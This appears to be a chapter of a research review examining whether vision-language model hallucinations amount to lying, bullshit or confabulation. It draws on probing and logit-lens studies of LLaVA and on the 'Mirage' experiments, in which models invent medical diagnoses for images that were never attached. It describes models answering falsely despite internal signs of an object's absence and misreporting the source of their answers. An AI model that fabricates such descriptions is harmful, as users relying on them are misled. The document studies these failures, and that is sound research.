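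In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) use a related definition that divides honesty in vision-language models into self-knowledge (recognising the limits of what one knows and can do) and self-expression (faithfully conveying what one knows). They separate this from hallucination, which concerns whether a description is accurate. They test models with questions that the picture can't answer and measure how often a model declines.

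The two halves of this definition describe different faults. If LLaVA can't tell a post from a lamp at that distance and has no internal sign of the difficulty, it lacks self-knowledge. We wouldn't call a man dishonest for misreading a road sign because he didn't realise he needed glasses. If the model has such a sign and still answers with a plain "yes", it fails at self-expression, which is nearer to dishonesty in the ordinary sense. A refusal rate can't separate these faults. It can't establish honesty either, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score without any self-knowledge.

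### Indifference to truth

A speaker can also say something without caring whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit in a 1986 essay and considered it a greater enemy of the truth than lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, while a bullshitter ignores it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town's residents that they make it wonderful. He doesn't know or care whether this is true, or whether they believe it, as long as they think he is sincere.

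Frankfurt's bullshitter does hide what he is doing. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Frankfurt: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The politician pretends to be telling the residents something about their town when he is really trying to make an impression. Similarly, if LLaVA's answer came from its language prior, the user is getting a likely continuation of the text when she thinks she is getting a report on the photograph.

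The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. As Fisher explains, they distinguish hard bullshit, in which the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is doing, from soft bullshit, in which he has no such intention. A speaker produces soft bullshit whenever he is indifferent to the truth of what he says, and they count having no attitude towards truth as indifference. On this reading, a language model with no mind, and so no attitude towards truth, would still produce soft bullshit.

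The account's main strength is that a model's lack of beliefs or intentions defeats the charge of lying but supports the charge of indifference to the truth. Fisher replies that this argument proves too much. If indifference is a state of mind, a mindless system can't have it. Even if it is only the lack of an attitude, Frankfurt was writing about speakers, and being a speaker normally requires intentions. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" haven't greeted anyone, so there is nothing for them to be indifferent about.

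Fisher nevertheless thinks the comparison is useful and proposes a version that doesn't require mental states. "Mindless bullshitting" means answering a factual question with content that the system has not assessed for truth. The test is whether the system has some procedure for checking the content against available information before the user gets it. The procedure doesn't have to be reliable, so a model that checks a claim against a bad source and repeats the error isn't bullshitting, just as a person with bad evidence isn't.

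This version was designed for text-only models, and a vision-language model is a harder case because it receives evidence along with the question. Some models clearly ignored that evidence. MultiModal-GPT, for example, answered "yes" to all of POPE's adversarial questions, so the picture had no effect on its answers. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, answers "yes" far more often for objects that are present than for absent ones. When it falsely described apples at the fruit stand, its answer depended on the image tokens for the papayas, so even that answer was not indifferent to the picture in the way that MultiModal-GPT's answers were.

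Whether LLaVA-1.5 assesses its answers is less clear. The image tokens influence the scores for "yes" and "no", but they can do so without the model checking its answer against the image. Fisher's examples of assessment are mostly separate steps, such as comparing a draft with online sources. Programs that check each object in a caption against the picture and remove the doubtful ones would count as assessment, even when they make mistakes. If the ordinary computation of the next word can also count, LLaVA's lamp could be an honest error. If only a separate step counts, all of its unchecked answers are mindless bullshitting, including the correct ones.

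That last result is the strongest objection to using this account for single answers. The account describes how a system works in general, so it doesn't distinguish the false lamp from a dog the model correctly reported a moment earlier. Whether the account applies also depends on how developers train a model. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5's reasoning model for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, including tasks where an image was missing. Training like this gives truth some influence over the output, so it is harder to call the whole system indifferent to truth.

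### Confabulation and Anton syndrome

Each alternative so far involves some fault in the speaker's relation to the truth, but confabulation is usually an excuse, since people who confabulate believe what they say. In *Brain Fiction* (2005), the philosopher William Hirstein writes that a person confabulates if she makes a claim that she confidently believes but that is badly grounded, and she doesn't know it is badly grounded but should. He thinks that in clinical confabulation, a damaged system for memory or perception typically produces a false report, and the processes that would normally check the report fail to stop it.

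Anton syndrome is a striking example involving vision. It is named after Gabriel Anton, an Austrian neurologist who described cases in the 1890s. People with the syndrome are blind, usually because a stroke or injury has damaged the visual areas on both sides of the brain, but they insist that they can see. If a doctor asks what is in the room, they may describe people, clothes or furniture that aren't there. When they bump into a chair, they may blame poor light or say that they have lost their glasses. One explanation is that they mistake mental images for sight.

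Vision-language models resemble these patients in some respects. Both can give a fluent description that suits the setting, with no apparent motive to deceive and no sign of doubt, and both can explain away evidence against it. The model that blamed its own crop for an aeroplane's missing stabiliser acted much like a patient who blames the light. Hirstein's two failures also have a rough counterpart in LLaVA, because its encoder or language prior can suggest a lamp that isn't there and it has no separate step to reject the suggestion.

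But several of his conditions are hard to apply to a model:

| Condition | Patient with Anton syndrome | LLaVA and the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it | Says there is a lamp in the room | Answers "yes" |
| Believes it | Tries to move around like a sighted person | There is no behaviour apart from the text to support this |
| Has poor grounds | Has no usable vision | Depends on whether the lamp came from the picture or from a prior |
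| Doesn't know the grounds are poor | Denies being blind | It is unclear what would count as knowing |
| Should know | A healthy person would notice going blind | A better model would notice that there was no lamp |
| Is confident | Answers without hesitation | "Yes" scored above "no", perhaps only slightly |

The most important difference between LLaVA and patients who confabulate is belief. We have good reason to think that the patients are sincere, because they act on what they say and may hurt themselves as a result. LLaVA's "yes" has no consequences for LLaVA, and LLaVA does nothing else that could show whether it believes the lamp is there. Anyone who denies that models have beliefs must therefore reject the confabulation account as well as the charge of lying. Bortolotti emphasises poor grounding, and de Boer and colleagues emphasise observable behaviour. Both approaches make "confabulation"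 easier to apply to a model, but the word then no longer implies that the model is sincere.

A patient with Anton syndrome also gets no usable information from her eyes, while LLaVA receives image tokens that affect its answers. Her closest counterpart is a model that describes an image nobody supplied. She could once see, and could tell whether she was seeing, until an injury took away both abilities. LLaVA may never have had anything like the ability to tell whether it is seeing. Its correct answers come from the same process as its false ones, so its mention of the lamp is not a departure from a healthy state.

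The best argument for calling the lamp a confabulation is that the term describes a plausible false answer without assuming a motive. A person who fills a gap without noticing is innocent, but a model could give the same false answer after it detected no lamp, because it had learned that users prefer a definite answer. A researcher who calls every hallucination a confabulation assumes that this never happens, and so may excuse a dishonest answer.

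### What each account requires

For LLaVA's "yes" to fall under each account, a researcher would have to show the following:

| Account | Belief | Intention | Misreported source | Disregard for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, traditional definition | That there is no lamp | To make the user believe there is one | Not needed | Not needed |
| Lying, as MASK measures it | Consistent neutral answers that there is no lamp | Assumed from the pressure prompt | Not needed | Not needed |
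| Lying, as *Truthful AI* redefines it | Not needed | Not needed, but the answer must serve the system's benefit | Not needed | The answer follows the benefit and not the picture |
| Deception, OpenAI's definition | Not needed | Not needed | The answer misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions | Not needed |
| Failure of self-expression | An internal sign that it can't tell, or that there is no lamp | Not needed | The answer hides this sign | Not needed |
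| Bullshit, Frankfurt's account | Not needed | To hide what the speaker is really doing | The answer passes for a report on the picture | Indifference to whether there is a lamp |
| Mindless bullshitting, Fisher's account | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Nothing assessed the answer for truth |
| Confabulation, Hirstein's account | That there is a lamp | None to deceive | Not needed | Poor grounds that the model should have noticed but didn't |

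## Whether internal signs of absence amount to knowledge

Most charges of dishonesty against LLaVA depend on what the model registered before it wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether an object was in a picture. If nothing inside it distinguished a picture with a lamp from one without, it had no knowledge to misreport. Researchers look for such a distinction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They often find one, but it is harder to show that the distinction amounts to knowing whether the lamp is there.

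### How researchers read activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To build one for lamps, she would run LLaVA on many photographs, record the vector *h* at a fixed point in the network, and label each vector according to whether the photograph shows a lamp. The simplest kind of probe learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* for the formula

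$$P(\text{lamp}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but suppose *h* had only two, and training produced *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. A photograph with *h* = (2, 1) would get a score of 2, which σ converts to a probability of 88 percent, and one with *h* = (0, 1) would get −2, or 12 percent. The probe receives only *h*, not the picture or the question. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

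What a probe detects depends on its labels. *HALP* (2026) trains probes to predict a hallucination before the model writes anything, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses probes to study answers about images that nobody supplied. A probe that predicts hallucinations may have learned to recognise blurred pictures or difficult questions rather than the absence of an object.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the matrix *W*, which normally turns the model's last internal vector into word scores, and applies it to a vector *h* from an earlier layer *l*:

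$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(l)})$$

If "dog" ranks near the top of the vocabulary at a layer's image tokens for the dog, that layer represents the dog in a form close to the one the model uses to write the word.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied the logit lens to 5,000 COCO photographs. For each object, they recorded the highest probability that its name reached at any image token in any layer. In both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, this probability tended to be higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. They then subtracted the vector for an object's name from the image tokens. In LLaVA, this removed 86 percent of hallucinated objects from the captions but only 7 percent of real ones. Hallucinated objects therefore seem to leave a weaker trace in the image tokens, though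 there must be some trace for the subtraction to work.

DeCo, another method from 2024, is based on the idea that earlier layers may favour the correct object even when the last layer doesn't. It selects an intermediate layer and uses that layer's scores to correct the final ones.

A low score for "lamp" shows little evidence of a lamp at that point in the network, not that the model represents the lamp as absent. Similarly, leaving Anna's name off a guest list is different from writing that she isn't coming, even if a careful reader could infer her absence from the list.

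### Neurons that respond to absent words

For *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) made pairs of photographs that differed in one respect, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. They then asked yes/no questions for which the correct answer was "yes" for only one picture in each pair. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 95.2 percent of the questions correctly when the answer was "yes" but only 48.0 percent when it was "no". On open questions such as "What is the dog lying on?", it was correct 88.6 percent of the time, so it could usually tell what the picture showed.

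Each layer of the language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes the vector for each token separately. Researchers call the units of this network neurons, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has 352,256 of them. Kim and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation at the word that distinguished the two pictures, such as "bed", and compared its values when the picture did and didn't show a bed. They divided the values into ranges and gave each neuron a score:

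$$S = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{P_k A_k}$$

*P*ₖ is the share of values in range *k* when the word matches the picture, and *A*ₖ is the share when it doesn't. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if there were just two ranges, high and low, a neuron with high activity for 80 percent of the words that don't match the picture and 20 percent of those that do would score 1 − 2√(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.2.

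The neurons with the highest scores were mostly in the middle layers. They activated similarly for different absent words, such as "woman" and "boy", but differently for the same word depending on the picture. They therefore seem to respond more to a mismatch between word and picture than to the word itself.

To find out whether these neurons affect the model's answers, the researchers changed 900 of them, about a quarter of one percent of the total. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

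| Change | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 48.0 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 96.0 | 41.5 |
| Random neurons set to zero | 95.2 | 48.5 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 95.2 | 50.5 |
| Random neurons doubled | 95.2 | 47.7 |

The selected neurons help the model say "no", but only a little, since it still gave most of its correct "no" answers without them.

Kim and colleagues then trained a detector on the activations of high-scoring neurons. It distinguished absent words from present ones with an accuracy of 97.6 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and between 97.0 and 98.8 percent for the other models. These results are less impressive because they used only questions that the model had answered correctly. On those questions, the model's own answers separate present from absent perfectly, so the detector may simply have learned whatever made the model answer "no".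 Kim and colleagues call the detector linear in the main text, but in an appendix they describe a small network with a hidden layer of 128 units, which is more powerful than a linear probe.

A better test includes the questions the model got wrong. When the researchers replaced LLaVA's answers with the detector's, accuracy rose from 48.0 to 77.5 percent on the "no" questions and fell from 95.2 to 89.5 percent on the "yes" questions. So the detector must have corrected at least 57 percent of the model's false "yes" answers (29.5 of 52 percentage points). Another appendix shows that the neurons stay highly active for absent words even when the model wrongly answers "yes". This is good evidence that LLaVA can register a mismatch and still give the false answer.

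On POPE's adversarial questions, the detector raised accuracy for absent objects from 68.8 to 91.5 percent but lowered it for present ones from 90.7 to 78.2 percent. Overall accuracy rose by five points on these questions but fell slightly on the random ones, so part of the effect comes from the model answering "no" more often. In LLaVA's captions, the detector reduced CHAIR-s only slightly, from 60.0 to 58.6 percent. Kim and colleagues observed that the neurons' activations weaken as the model writes more text.

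It is also unclear what these neurons detect. The researchers tested the detector on questions such as "Is this object used for hanging clothes?" for a picture of an empty hanger. The correct answer is "yes", although there are no clothes, and the detector got 90 percent of these questions right for LLaVA. This means that it usually didn't flag "clothes" as absent, which the researchers present as a strength. The neurons may respond when a description doesn't fit the picture, whether or not a named object is missing.

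### The lamp in 39 photographs

The July 2026 LessWrong post describes a test of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 39 photographs covering 13 categories of object. When asked about a lamp, the model answered "yes" in all 39 cases where the lamp was absent and all 39 where it was present, so its answers gave no information about whether the picture showed a lamp.

The author then examined the image tokens with the Jacobian lens, a method from the AI company Anthropic. The logit lens shows which words a vector already favours. The Jacobian lens estimates which words would become more likely, immediately or later in the text, if the vector changed slightly, and averages this effect over many inputs. These are the median ranks of the words at the image tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000:

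| Object | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent and not named | 430 | 3,142 |

Both methods put the three groups in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on the newer method. Naming an absent object made its word easier to read at the image tokens, but that word still ranked well below the words for objects in the picture.

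Each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the question could affect the image tokens only because the author put it before the image.

The author also asked the model to choose between two objects, with questions like "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?" The author tried each pair in both orders, and the model gave exactly the expected answer in 75 of 78 cases. Two of the other three answers were "Dalmatian" for a dog, and the only real mistake was calling a phone a car. The author concludes that the model had the right visual evidence but that its tendency to say "yes" overrode it.

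Layer-by-layer measurements at the position where the model writes its answer support this. The preference for "yes" over "no" began to grow around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20, and the curves were nearly the same for present and absent objects.

This is a small experiment by one author on one old model, and the unanimous "yes" is unusual even for that model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" to between 69 and 89 percent of POPE's questions about absent objects. Putting the question before the image may have made the model more likely to answer "yes".

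Another weakness of the ranks is that some words may rank high or low whatever the picture shows. The post describes a correction for this in a separate test of CLIP, but not for the ranks in the language model. Kim and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because it uses the same word with two different pictures.

### Equal attention to real and hallucinated objects

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model hallucinates objects because it attends too little to the image when it names them. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 COCO photographs. When the model named an object, its attention to the image was strongest in layers 20 to 27, and attention in those layers did not differ systematically between real and hallucinated objects. The supplement reports the same result for three other models, including Qwen2-VL-7B.

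Attention in earlier layers may still differ. In the same paper, a rival method that uses attention in layers 5 to 18 detected hallucinated objects with an F1 score of 68 percent.

The attended image tokens did differ in content. When LLaVA correctly mentioned a suitcase, the logit lens decoded those tokens as "suit" and "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When the model hallucinated a handbag, the attended region was decoded as "bottle", and when it hallucinated a bicycle, the region was decoded as "truck" or "motor".

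Wang and colleagues made this into a detector, which flags an object if none of the three most attended image tokens reads as a word similar to the object's name. It caught 80 percent of the hallucinated objects, and 79 percent of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. Many of the objects it missed presumably had image tokens that matched the false word, as when the papayas at the fruit stand read as "apple". In those cases, those tokens contain no sign of the object's absence for the model to conceal.

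The researchers also masked the attended regions and had the model describe the picture again. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared from the description, and the researchers attribute these to unclear visual evidence. They attribute the rest to expectations about the scene. In an example from the supplement, Shikra-7B still described a microwave in a kitchen that had none after the masking. When it first wrote "microwave", it was attending to a region that the logit lens decoded as "vent".

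This case is more relevant to honesty, because the model drew on a region with a more accurate reading than the word it wrote. When the researchers used the scores from such regions to choose the word, "a ventilation system" replaced the microwave in the caption. But these readings can be crude. In another caption, the correction replaced two benches with two "Hinweis signs", from the German word for "notice".

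The logit lens also works less well on some other models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it produced meaningful words only in the last one or two layers, and the detector's F1 fell from 79 to 70 percent. The earlier layers may still contain the information in a form that the logit lens can't turn into readable words.

*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a probe's output appears to match a hallucination. LLaVA described two benches in a photograph of a skateboarder, although there were none. The probe gave a high probability of a bench at some of the image tokens, which the model processes before it writes anything. The researchers interpret this as a false internal belief. But they trained the probe on the objects that LLaVA mentioned, not on those in the pictures, so it may have learned to recognise scenes in which LLaVA tends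 to write "bench".

### Asking the model about its own caption

Researchers can sometimes find a conflict without reading activations. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B write captions, then asked about each object separately without showing the models the captions. The models answered "no" for 44 to 62 percent of the objects they had hallucinated. In random pairs of one real and one hallucinated object, the probability of "yes" was higher for the real object 90 to 95 percent of the time.

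The models repeated the error for the remaining hallucinated objects. Wang and Lai therefore trained a probe on the activations at the object words, using automatic signals instead of human labels, and ranked all the mentions by risk with it. The riskiest 35 percent of mentions included 68 to 82 percent of the hallucinated objects that the models confidently affirmed and 17 to 29 percent of the real objects that they affirmed.

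Therefore, when the model gave the same false answer twice, its activations often still contained some sign of the error. MASK would probably treat such consistent answers as showing that the model believed the object was there, although the activations would partly suggest otherwise.

But the probe may be detecting uncertainty about a word rather than the absence of an object, since its training signals included how unusual the activations were and how uncertain an intermediate layer's next-word prediction was. The probe also added little to asking the models the separate question. With the same number of refusals, using both let through only 22 fewer hallucinated objects on COCO, across four models, than using the question alone.

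### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation in a language model is like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each criterion is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein had text-only models in mind, but the criteria also apply to a model's representation of a picture.

Accuracy means the readings are usually true on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. The evidence about absent objects meets this standard fairly well. Kim and colleagues' detector gave the right answer for LLaVA on 83.5 percent of the team's own questions and 85 to 88 percent of POPE's. In the lamp experiment, objects in the picture ranked much higher than absent ones.

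A probe's high accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in a set of test questions. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had scored over 80 percent on simple facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had learned a property that matched truth only in the original sentences.

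Coherence requires a representation to stay the same when a claim is paraphrased and to reverse when it is negated. The representation should also cover combinations, such as "a dog and a lamp". The lamp experiment provides little evidence of this. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens rank individual words, so neither gives a reading for the whole claim "there is no lamp". Naming an absent object in a question also moved its median rank from 430 to 111, although the question gave no new information about the picture. A good test would compare the activations for "Is there a lamp?" and "Is the picture free of lamps?"

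If uniformity holds, the same way of reading the model should work across different subjects. Kim and colleagues' detector transferred from their own questions to POPE and to questions about relations between objects, which suggests some uniformity. But on the relation questions, it raised LLaVA's overall accuracy only from 67.6 to 70.8 percent. Additional training on questions about attributes, such as colour, raised accuracy on those questions from 62.3 to 66.9 percent. The LessWrong experiment covered only 13 categories of object, so it can't show whether the pattern extends much further.

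Use is the most important criterion for the charge of dishonesty. It requires the model to rely on the representation when generating text, as a person relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

The LessWrong author did this for objects that were present. Swapping the directions for "dog" and "cat" in the activations made LLaVA describe the Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. Swapping "car" and "plane" made it mention a sky that wasn't in the picture, while swapping the directions for two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect. LLaVA therefore seems to use at least some of this readable content when it describes a picture.

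There is much less evidence that the model uses signs of absence. The preference for "yes" developed in almost the same way whether or not the object was there. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, setting the selected neurons to zero reduced correct "no" answers by 6.5 points, so the model did use those neurons, but not much.

A lie would also have to meet this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a system deceive, just as they would help it tell the truth. In the lamp experiment, LLaVA said "yes" whether or not there was a lamp, so its answers were more like those of Frankfurt's bullshitter than a liar's. If a sign of absence didn't affect the answer, the answer can't have been an attempt to hide that absence.

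### What a probe can read and what the model can use

A probe can find information that the model can't use, because the probe is trained on labels from outside the model and can combine activations in ways that no later layer does. For example, a researcher might be able to read the absence of a lamp from LLaVA's activations even if the rest of the model couldn't use them to answer "no".

This objection is weaker against the logit lens, which needs no training labels and uses the model's own matrix for choosing words. But LLaVA doesn't write words at the positions of the image tokens. Information the lens reads there can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the positions where the model writes its answer, in a form that later layers can use.

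The choice between a lamp and a dog weakens the objection further. LLaVA itself answered correctly in almost every case, without a probe, so the information that distinguished the two objects was available to the model as well as to the researcher. Its false "yes" can't be explained by a complete inability to use the picture.

However, the model could choose "dog" because it had stronger evidence for the dog, without judging that there was no lamp. Someone can tell which of two suitcases is heavier without knowing if either is over the airline's weight limit. Answering the yes/no question requires a similar limit, below which the evidence for a lamp is too weak to justify "yes". Researchers could test this by asking LLaVA to choose between two absent objects, such as a lamp and a vase, and allowing it to answer "neither".

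The choice and the false "yes" also came from separate runs, as did the correct count of the waterlilies and the false description. Naming both objects may start a comparison that doesn't happen when the question names only one. A person who blurts out that 17 times 6 is 92 may be able to work out the right answer, but he isn't hiding it if he hasn't done so yet.

The ranks and the neurons are evidence from the same run as the false answer, while the choice comes from a different run. To connect the choice to the false answer, researchers could find the activations that lead the model to choose "dog" and check whether they also occur when it says "yes" to the lamp. They could then strengthen or remove those activations in the yes/no run. If strengthening them changed the answer to "no", the model would have had usable evidence against the lamp that was too weak to determine its answer.

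The neurons that Kim and colleagues found come closest to this. They respond to a mismatch in the same run that produces the false answer, and they push the model slightly towards "no". The false answer is more plausibly a failure of self-expression than a lie, because it doesn't fully reflect what the model has registered. A man with a broken toe may answer "fine, thanks" out of habit when a neighbour asks how he is. We can say he knows about the toe because he also limps, avoids the stairs and tells his doctor. Researchers have found far fewer ways in which LLaVA's internal sign of a missing object affects its behaviour.

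## What models say when the image is missing or cannot answer the question

Suppose a user asks a model whether there is a lamp in a photograph but forgets to attach the photograph. Without an image, the encoder cannot misread anything and the connector cannot lose detail, so perceptual error is ruled out. If the model still describes a brass lamp behind a dog, it must have fabricated the description from the wording of the prompt and what it learned in training. However, a model may invent a whole picture for different reasons than it adds objects to real ones.

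A missing image also makes it easier to say what the model should have registered. The input contains no image tokens, and an honest model only has to point out that there is no image. By contrast, researchers can dispute whether LLaVA's activations register the absence of a lamp in a picture.

### Questions about images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, use the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. To measure how often models produce one, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. They sent the questions without images or further instructions, and GPT-5 judged the responses. A response counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

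On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60 percent of the questions. They included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. Many of the invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of 98 people. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

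The judging rule could make the rate too high, because it counts a response as a mirage for not mentioning that the image is missing, even if the response gives general information and describes no picture. It could also make the rate too low, because it excludes responses that describe an invented X-ray in detail but call the diagnosis uncertain.

The rate also depends on the prompt. When told to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages for 90 to 100 percent of the questions. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' consumer apps than through their APIs, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Both additions imply that there is an image, so the models err partly because they believe the prompt, or at least go along with it.

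A mirage could do serious harm in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, without attaching any of the images. The model often answered "normal" and sometimes gave no diagnosis, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers falsely stated in the prompts that there was one attachment, so the test resembles a failed upload more than a forgotten one.

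### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and divided the second accuracy by the first:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical ones near the top.

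Lucky guesses raise this ratio. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that answered 70 percent of them correctly with the scans could guess at random without them and still keep about 71 percent of its accuracy (50 / 70).

For three of the benchmarks, the paper also gives the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images. These are the resulting accuracies in percent, with images first and without images second:

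| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 / 43.8 | 65.5 / 43.9 | 76.0 / 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 / 44.9 | 65.9 / 49.2 | 68.0 / 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 / 32.1 | 77.8 / 37.9 | 81.0 / 44.6 |

Across these nine pairs, the models kept an average of 63 percent of their accuracy without images. Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy gained from adding them. The table contradicts this for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, the model scored 32.1 percent without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA the gain was slightly larger than the score without images. Gemini 3 Pro may make better use of images than the other two models, or it may have declined to answer more often without them.

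Still, the scores without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA are well above the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. The text of a question can therefore reveal a good deal about its answer.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. The questions came from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark. On a held-out test, the model outperformed all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It must have learned regularities in the questions and answers, much as a student might notice that the longest option is usually correct. The radiologists had no such training. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can interpret X-rays, though the result doesn't show that the larger models got their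 scores in the same way.

The benchmark results are also weak evidence about whether models choose to bluff, because the instructions for most of the benchmarks included "You MUST select exactly one answer", and those for VQA-RAD stated that the model had been given a radiology image. Phantom-0 is the better test of what models do when they are free to object.

To make benchmarks depend more on vision, Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74 to 77 percent of the questions in the three benchmarks above. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49 percent of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the method probably discards many questions that do require the image.

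### Whether a mirage differs in kind from a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage differs in kind from a hallucination. In their terms, a hallucination adds unsupported details within a valid "epistemic frame", as when a model describes a lamp that isn't in the photograph it was given. In a mirage, the frame itself is false because the model responds as if it had been given an image when it hadn't.

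The distinction reflects a real difference in what is false. Suppose someone asks which planet a picture shows, with a picture of Mars in mind, but attaches no image. If the model answers that the image shows Mars, it has named the right planet but falsely implied that it saw an image. Telling a blind user "I can see a lamp" is the same fault when the word "lamp" came from a language prior. A mirage is therefore a clear case of a model misreporting the source of its answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

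It is less clear that mirages have a different cause. The main evidence comes from GPT-5.1 answering benchmark questions without images under two sets of instructions. The first didn't mention that the images were missing. The second said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the second set on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 subjects, the model did better with the first set in 23 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it behaves as though it had an image, and can then use hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it is guessing.

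The warning could have lowered accuracy for other reasons. It made the prompt less like the benchmark's usual format, which seems to matter, since just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. If a model has seen some of the questions in training, a familiar prompt may help it recall the answers. The request for a reason may also have led GPT-5.1 to prefer answers it could defend from the text. Asadi and colleagues accept that their account of the mechanism is an inference that still needs testing inside the models.

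Many cases fall between a good photograph and none. A model that reads a number through a coffee stain invents a small part of an image, and one that describes a nearly black photograph invents most of it. Researchers could fade photographs step by step, then remove the image tokens entirely, and record how often a model makes things up at each stage. A steady rise would suggest that the same process produces errors about poor images and descriptions of missing ones, while a sudden jump when the tokens were removed would support a difference in kind between the two.

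### Text patterns or a false internal image

A model could also ignore an image that it does have, and answer as if there were none. *Mirage Probes* looks for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers had each model answer every question with and without its image, and used the pair of responses to label the one given with the image:

- Mirage-like: both responses gave the same answer in much the same words.
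- Non-mirage-like: without the image, the model said that it couldn't answer or was unsure.
- Ambiguous: the model invented an answer without the image but gave a different answer or description with it. The researchers left these cases out.

The first label doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. A model asked what colour the grass is may answer "green" from the text alone, and may give the same answer after using the photograph.

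To keep the topic from giving the label away, the researchers rephrased each question four times and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage-like response and another didn't. They then trained linear probes on these pairs, which share an image and differ only slightly in the question. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses. The figures are percentages of correct labels, and guessing would get 50:

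| | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, probe | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words only | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, words only | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

The probes beat the word classifier in every column, but often only slightly. On a larger set of examples without the matched pairs, the word classifier beat these probes on all three benchmarks for both models. The activations seem to contain some information about mirage-like answers beyond the wording, but the evidence comes mostly from VQA-RAD.

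Another kind of probe used the difference between the model's activations with and without the image, and was correct in 71 to 97 percent of cases. This accuracy is hard to interpret because the non-mirage label depends on the model declining to answer without the image. The probe's input includes activations from that run, so it may only be detecting the refusal.

The researchers found no signal in the vision encoder or the connector. This is unsurprising for the matched pairs, because a typical encoder processes the image without the question and so produces the same vectors for both members of a pair.

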